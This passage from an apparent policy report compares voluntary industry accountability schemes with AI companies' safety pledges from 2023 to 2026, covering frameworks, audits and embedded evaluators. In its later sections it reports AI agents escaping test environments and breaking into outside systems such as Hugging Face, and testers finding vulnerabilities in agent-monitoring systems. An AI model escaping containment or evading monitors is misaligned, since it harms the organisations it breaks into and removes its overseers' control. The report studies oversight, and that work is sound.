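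GNI accredits the assessors, which are mostly law and accounting firms. GNI's *Company Assessments* records, for example, that Deloitte's Danish firm was accredited in 2014. Each company then picks an accredited assessor and pays it, so the assessor has the same financial reason to be lenient as a palm oil auditor. Unlike the auditor, the assessor does not decide whether the company passes.

Assessors look at the company's policies and at how it handled particular government demands. Policies alone would show little, since a company could have an excellent procedure for narrowing demands and never use it. When GNI published its first results, it said that to its knowledge no organisation had previously reviewed such cases.

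The company sees the draft report first. It may correct factual errors and suggest some revisions and redactions under rules for privileged and confidential material, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. The report then goes to a small task force of GNI members, who make an initial finding and recommendations. GNI's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* explains that GNI draws each task force from its Accountability Committee, which any member can join after training and a promise of confidentiality. The board, which includes companies, campaigners, academics and investors, makes the final decision.

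Involving campaigners makes it harder for the companies to quietly excuse one another. But the campaigners rely on a report that the assessed company has had a chance to edit, and they cannot check the company's files to see what the assessor left out.

GNI publishes a summary of the assessments but keeps the assessors' own reports confidential. *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), which covers the 2021/2022 assessments, is about 80 pages long and includes case studies. GNI also publishes a short account of the decision on each company.

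The published results don't report any company failing. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo passed in the first cycle, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. Five companies passed in 2015/2016 and 11 in 2018/2019. In the fourth cycle, the board again found that the companies were making good-faith efforts, according to GNI's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. GNI's list of past public reports, *Assessment Reports*, ends with that cycle.

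A perfect record could mean that only companies that already take the principles seriously are willing to join. The test is also easy to pass. A company that made serious mistakes can show good faith by improving its procedures, and the board can recommend changes instead of failing it. The board also has a reason to be lenient, because its harshest penalty is ending a company's membership, which would end any influence GNI has over that company. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

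### What the law hides from assessors

Even assessors with no financial ties to a company did not have full access to its information. In its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), GNI acknowledged that attorney–client privilege and other concerns had limited what the assessors could see.

Attorney–client privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers. If the company shows them to an outsider, it may lose that protection, and an opponent in a later lawsuit could demand them. Lawyers usually decide how to respond to a government demand, so the documents that best explain the company's reasoning are often privileged. A company can take this risk, but its lawyers will normally advise against it.

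American authorities can demand data from an internet company for national security purposes and forbid the company to reveal the demand. An assessor who asks for a sample of cases will then get one that excludes these demands, and may not be able to learn how many are missing. A company that handles ordinary police requests carefully could therefore pass the assessment even if it handles the secret demands carelessly.

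This problem became public in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). On 10 October the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped found GNI, resigned. EFF (2013) wrote in its letter that the decision was difficult because it valued the collaboration between companies and outside members, but it had lost confidence that the companies could speak freely about their own privacy and security systems. EFF said in its press release that it could no longer sign joint statements knowing that the government had blocked companies from sharing crucial information.

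EFF also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly introduced into a company's systems. This objection is more serious than a complaint about a few missing documents, because it implies that a favourable finding could mislead users about the surveillance they had most reason to fear.

GNI responded to the leaks by pressing for a change in the law while continuing its assessments. In July 2013, three months before EFF left, the Global Network Initiative (2013) joined companies and campaigners in a letter asking the American government to be more transparent about its demands. In January 2014 the government agreed to let companies publish the number of national security demands they received, in broad ranges such as 0 to 999. These figures gave the public some idea of the scale, but assessors still could not examine how a company had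 handled any individual demand.

GNI's approach was reasonable, since the companies could not legally have told their assessors more, but it did not answer EFF's point about the value of a favourable finding in the meantime. In 2016 another outside member, the human rights centre at New York University's business school, left GNI. Its directors announced the decision in an open letter (Labowitz and Posner, 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*).

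### Two opposite gaps

The DNA companies' pledge is much easier to check than the internet companies'. A tester can place an order and see whether the company stops it, without access to its files or lawyers. Yet the IGSC has gone without regular tests since 2009, while GNI built an elaborate process for judging conduct that outsiders can only partly see.

Different membership requirements may explain some of this. An IGSC member passes one test at entry and then supervises itself, which suits companies that compete on price. A GNI member has to pay for an assessment every few years and let campaigners discuss the results. That probably keeps some companies out, although no member has yet publicly failed an assessment. Repeated testing would make the IGSC's promise more credible, but without a law requiring screening, it might also lead some members to stop screening, as some of their competitors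 do.

Governments can make up for this weakness in DNA synthesis because they want the companies to keep their promise. The US government now uses research grants to reward suppliers that pass a test. GNI cannot expect the same help because its members promise to resist some government requests. A government that obtains a user's emails has no reason to punish the company for handing them over too easily.

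## AI company commitments of 2023 and 2024 and how far they were kept

The AI industry's first two big pledges, made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, had no entry test like the gene synthesis companies', no assessors like GNI's, and no penalties. Outsiders have to judge compliance mostly from what the companies choose to publish. On that evidence, the largest AI developers did much of what they promised in 2023, and most other signatories showed much less. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten of the 16 companies that first signed at Seoul had published the safety framework they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had written the first such framework, dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough.

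### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is three pages long. Signatories promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts try to make new models do dangerous things before release ("red-teaming")
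- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system
- publish reports on what significant new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
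- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. One of the more concrete commitments is to protect the weights by limiting access to employees who need it for their jobs and running the kind of insider-threat programme that the company uses for its most valuable trade secrets.

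Other promises are about as vague as the American chemical industry's code on pollution, which called for reductions without specifying an amount. Companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. They must publish tests of dangerous capabilities only to the extent they judge responsible. The text sets no minimum amount of red-teaming.

The scope is also narrow. In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything the industry had released, so a company slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that the promises didn't cover. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best, which covers more companies but still leaves out a popular new model slightly weaker than the company's flagship.

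### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the 16 original signatories had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and Elon Musk's xAI. This coverage was wide for the time, although Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

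The signatories reaffirmed most of the White House promises, and each also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each framework to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company would stay below it, and set out what the company would do if it could not. In the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

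That is a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 text, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Governments have a say "as appropriate". Signatories must explain how outsiders are involved in assessing the risks, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so. Signatories can withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would harm them more than it would benefit society. They can also change their approach later if they publicly explain why.

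Neither pledge set up a compliance body, though there was already some reason to think one was needed. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, almost six months later, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

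### Scoring what companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. One of the four indicators for the seventh commitment is whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection met the requirement, which was to name such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

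Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as model documentation, research papers and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed. The two agreed 76% of the time, which is only moderately good for yes-or-no questions, since random answers would match about half the time. The team says the vague wording of the commitments was a major cause of the disagreements.

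The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13.3%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so the researchers doubt that the head start explains the gap. They think the commitments better fit the early signatories' business. The scores support this, since the top six companies were all early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade association. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, was much smaller and scored only 36.7%. Being a large developer therefore seems to matter more than signing early.

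Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has no points in the paper's text and full marks in its table.)

These low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than broken commitments. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much danger.

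Companies have less excuse for silence on the sixth commitment. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

High scores can also be misleading. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average score for labelling to 92%. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Salesforce said it rewarded people who find flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

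The study also has no scores from before July 2023. Some leading companies may already have been red-teaming their models and publishing reports, and would have scored well without signing anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such a pledge should publish a report six months later on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside its actions, though the page is still the company's own account.

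### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Just after the deadline, it included 11 companies, one of which, xAI, had published only a draft. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12. Nvidia had been added, and xAI had finished its policy.

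Ten of those 12 were among the original Seoul signatories. The six that had still published nothing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them might argue that their systems are not advanced enough to count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition, though that would make their decision to sign odd.

Some of the ten frameworks predated the pledge. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced similar ones. Most of the others came after the Seoul summit, so the deadline probably prompted several companies to write something down.

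METR also compared what the 12 policies contain:

| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

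The four companies that set no conditions for halting development were all original Seoul signatories, so they had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Cohere's framework has the biggest gaps. It deals with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, most of which are not the severe risks the frameworks were supposed to address.

The table is also generous to companies, because it marks an element as present even when the wording is weak. For instance, xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Comparing the text of the policies also can't show whether companies follow them.

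### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. According to Fortune (2025), the model almost certainly fell within the scope of the White House commitments, under which Google had agreed to publish such reports.

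Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product team, said in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But days earlier, as TIME pointed out, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. These found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

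In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers and treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that it had given U.K. AISI the model only after its release.

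Google has a reasonable defence for the delay. Neither pledge sets a deadline for publishing a report, and Google says it tested the model before releasing it. The Seoul text also did not clearly oblige Google to give the British institute early access, since it refers mainly to the governments of countries where companies have their headquarters. Google's case is weaker on outside testers, because signatories promised to explain how outsiders were involved, and Google identified some of them only after journalists asked. The excuse that the release was experimental is also weak, because it would let a company postpone any safety report by calling a finished product a trial.

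Other companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released a research tool in February 2025 and published its report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was not at the frontier because OpenAI had better ones. That is probably correct under the September 2023 wording. xAI had released Grok 4 in July but had still not published a report for it when the parliamentarians wrote their letter.

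The accusation that Google had broken its promise brought some bad publicity, Google denied it, and the dispute ended there. Nobody had the authority to decide whether Google had broken the promise, whereas an arbitrator could settle disagreements between clothing brands and unions about what the Bangladesh Accord required.

### Anthropic's change of policy

A company can also rewrite its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the model for many of the Seoul frameworks, set if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it could not put them in place, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

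The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed the company to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. In the same month, though, Anthropic relaxed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks in question.

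The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by governments, for example, moved from the first category to the second. Anthropic will still delay an extremely capable model if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if all of them have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Neither condition applies in a close race with careless competitors, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

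Anthropic gave several reasons, mainly a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not say that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added that the American government had become less interested in regulating AI, and that no company could reach the highest level of security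 without government help.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a published report admitting to high risk will get less attention. They add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

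Some people have reportedly lost trust in Anthropic. Since October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers had taken the policy's promise to pause as unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

On balance, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new version. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Every three to six months, it will also publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Outside review of the reports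 is required only in narrow circumstances.

The collective action argument is serious because a careless outsider can cause a disaster however well the signatories behave. It is also convenient for a company that makes money by continuing, and every competitor can use it. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it.

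The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But the Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its change at length.

No outsider had to agree to the change. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions. In the February policy, Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to show that their systems were safe, and whether they had succeeded. It suggests that, in the meantime, independent auditors and standards organisations might do this for companies that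 volunteer.

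## The White House Accord of 2026 and evaluators inside AI companies

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six AI companies each promised the White House that they would work with an independent auditor. Anthropic had suggested seven months earlier that such auditors might check companies that volunteered. The accord has no penalties and lets each company pick its own auditor, and no Chinese developer has signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also started letting outside researchers work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Researchers from METR have much the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, but OpenAI's assessors have less access than its chief executive promised.

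### The incidents of mid-2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models shared by developers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised on 12 September to do the same.

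### Four layers of checks

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The official text takes up one page, plus signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main provisions, under which each company is to have:

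1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
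4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Suppose an agent in training finds a way onto the open internet. Monitoring software in the first layer should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have tested that alarm, and the auditor should have checked whether the tests were any good. If the alarm fails anyway, the board committee should make the managers repair it, which could mean delaying a product.

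Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies have long used similar layers of checks. One weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is an easier test than whether they are good enough. A company that plans to review one in a hundred of its agents' sessions, and does so, could pass. Similarly, the chemical industry's certifiers checked management systems and could approve a plant with high emissions.

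The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually make the audits more demanding. The chocolate companies signed their protocol to avoid a law, but the accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump has resisted new AI rules, however, so the signatories have little reason to expect a federal law soon.

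### What the White House Accord leaves open

The White House Accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence or specify what they should test. The government does not choose or approve them either. Business Standard notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, so she would probably gain from stricter rules on who can do the work. But the conflict of interest she describes is real, and the White House Accord does nothing to prevent it.

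A signatory can also keep its auditor's report private, so the public may have to rely on the company's own account of the result. INPO keeps its grades of nuclear stations private too, but a federal regulator reports publicly on the same stations. The White House Accord gives no federal agency a comparable role.

Neither the auditor nor the board committee gains any new power to stop a release. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company could release the model first and fix them later. In June, Trump had ordered officials to set up a system for examining frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that system as voluntary too.

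The accord has no penalties. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that never hired an auditor would break no law, and it could leave the pledge at any time. It might lose some customers' trust and some goodwill in Washington.

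The incidents themselves may cost companies more than breaking a pledge would. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. But a company facing such lawsuits has a financial reason to improve its controls, even if the White House Accord gives it none.

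### The December milestones

On 4 October Trump announced a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. On 3 December some of its members met representatives of the six companies to set dates for carrying out the pledge. CNA quotes the White House statement on the main ones:

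- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have set up its internal team and hired an outside auditor "to monitor model safety".
- By 31 January 2027, they "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls".
- Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

The promise about the board is the weakest, because a company whose committee has not met by the end of January can say that it only aimed to hold a meeting.

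The promise about standards is firmer but ambiguous. "Minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum for all six companies or a set that each company writes for itself, and the word "internal" suggests the latter. The standards are also due a month after the auditors, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no settled standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but the company could also write its standards to fit what the auditor has found.

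In the White House statement, the companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by 31 December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. These controls are meant to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, the problem that led to the pledge. The companies have not committed to having the controls in place by that date.

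The milestones make the pledge easier to check, because by January outsiders can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and which one. But the chocolate companies also met their early deadlines, which mostly required signatures, and then missed the one that required checks on farms. Similarly, hiring an auditor is much easier than giving it full access and acting on what it finds.

### METR inside Anthropic

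Anthropic had gone further than the White House Accord required by the time officials set these dates. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend.

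Customer data, legally privileged information and the details of how Anthropic builds its models remain off limits. Legal privilege also limited what the Global Network Initiative's assessors could see at internet companies. It could restrict evaluators' access after a serious incident at an AI company, because a company's lawyers often run the investigation and may be able to claim privilege over much of the record.

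METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, CNA reports. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms took some negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report from earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

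The companies' concern is reasonable, because a detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. An evaluator with access to several companies is also an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

METR's earlier reports suggest that it is willing to criticise its hosts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems that automate AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later,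 so it evidently did not choose METR for leniency.

Evaluators with inside access have also found problems. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI and reported in October that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities there. These exercises tested the kind of control that the White House Accord requires and revealed faults that an audit of written procedures would probably have missed.

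Six people can examine only a small part of a company the size of Anthropic. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and thinks the arrangement should be judged by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the programme and hoped other developers would copy it.

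The comparison with banks is also imperfect because a bank's examiners work for a regulator, which the bank cannot dismiss, while METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have fewer rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but similar freedom to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging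 Face.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished versions of models and discussions with staff. OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

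Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in his newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo researchers will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models might secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

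OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot redact material simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it is not technically feasible.

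Apollo has less freedom to use what OpenAI's staff tell it. If an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that OpenAI cut a safety test short, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from inaccurate gossip, but it also gives the company some control over embarrassing, undocumented facts.

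Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Critics compared this with Altman's promise in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that evaluators find their blind spots through these conversations. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

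OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

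OpenAI is right that a narrow assignment can still be useful, since the three-week test of its monitoring found real vulnerabilities. Apollo's four claims are also more specific than anything in the White House Accord, and readers will be able to see which ones Apollo could not confirm. But an evaluator with a narrow assignment may miss a danger that nobody asked about. The auditors who visited Rana Plaza before it collapsed did not check the structure because their assignment did not include it.

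The restrictions on conversations are harder to defend, because people are less likely to mention a problem if their employer will find out. An OpenAI employee with a concern has to accept that risk or hope to be on the approved list. The firings may also lead some employees to keep quiet, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them were.

Mowshowitz concludes that the assessors are good choices and the work is valuable, but that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. OpenAI may well be keeping its promise under the White House Accord, which requires only some independent assessment, but not the stronger one its chief executive made 17 days earlier.

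The programmes differ most in how freely the evaluators can move around the company and publish:

| Evaluator | Assignment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with office space and systems access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No prior approval; limited redactions that METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Limited to a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
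| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | As the assessments require | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | As the assessment requires | After redactions |
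| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | As the assessment requires | After redactions, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, as palm oil growers choose their auditors. The White House's December statement suggests that other signatories will do the same, since it has the companies "hire" an auditor. Presumably they will also pay the auditor.

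METR is less financially dependent on the companies that host its evaluators than a palm oil auditor is on the companies it audits. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months to fund work including risk assessments and incident investigations. METR would survive losing its place at Anthropic, but it would lose its access there, and an evaluator without access to the leading companies has much less to evaluate. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

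Press reports on the two programmes do not mention fees, but the companies do provide support in kind. Anthropic supplies METR's hardware and office space, and OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. This support is hard to avoid because confidential work has to happen on the company's own systems.

Some of the evaluators have other interests. Faculty's parent company sells consulting to large businesses, and might want more work from Anthropic. At OpenAI, Goodfire will help the company's researchers, the "primary audience" for its work, find faults during training. That may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Goodfire would be poorly placed to judge later whether the training had gone well.

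The Gujarat trial suggests remedies such as assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having someone else repeat a sample of their tests. None of these arrangements is in place for AI companies, and they would be difficult to introduce while so few organisations can do the work. METR is already at both companies. Earlier in 2026, it also led a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

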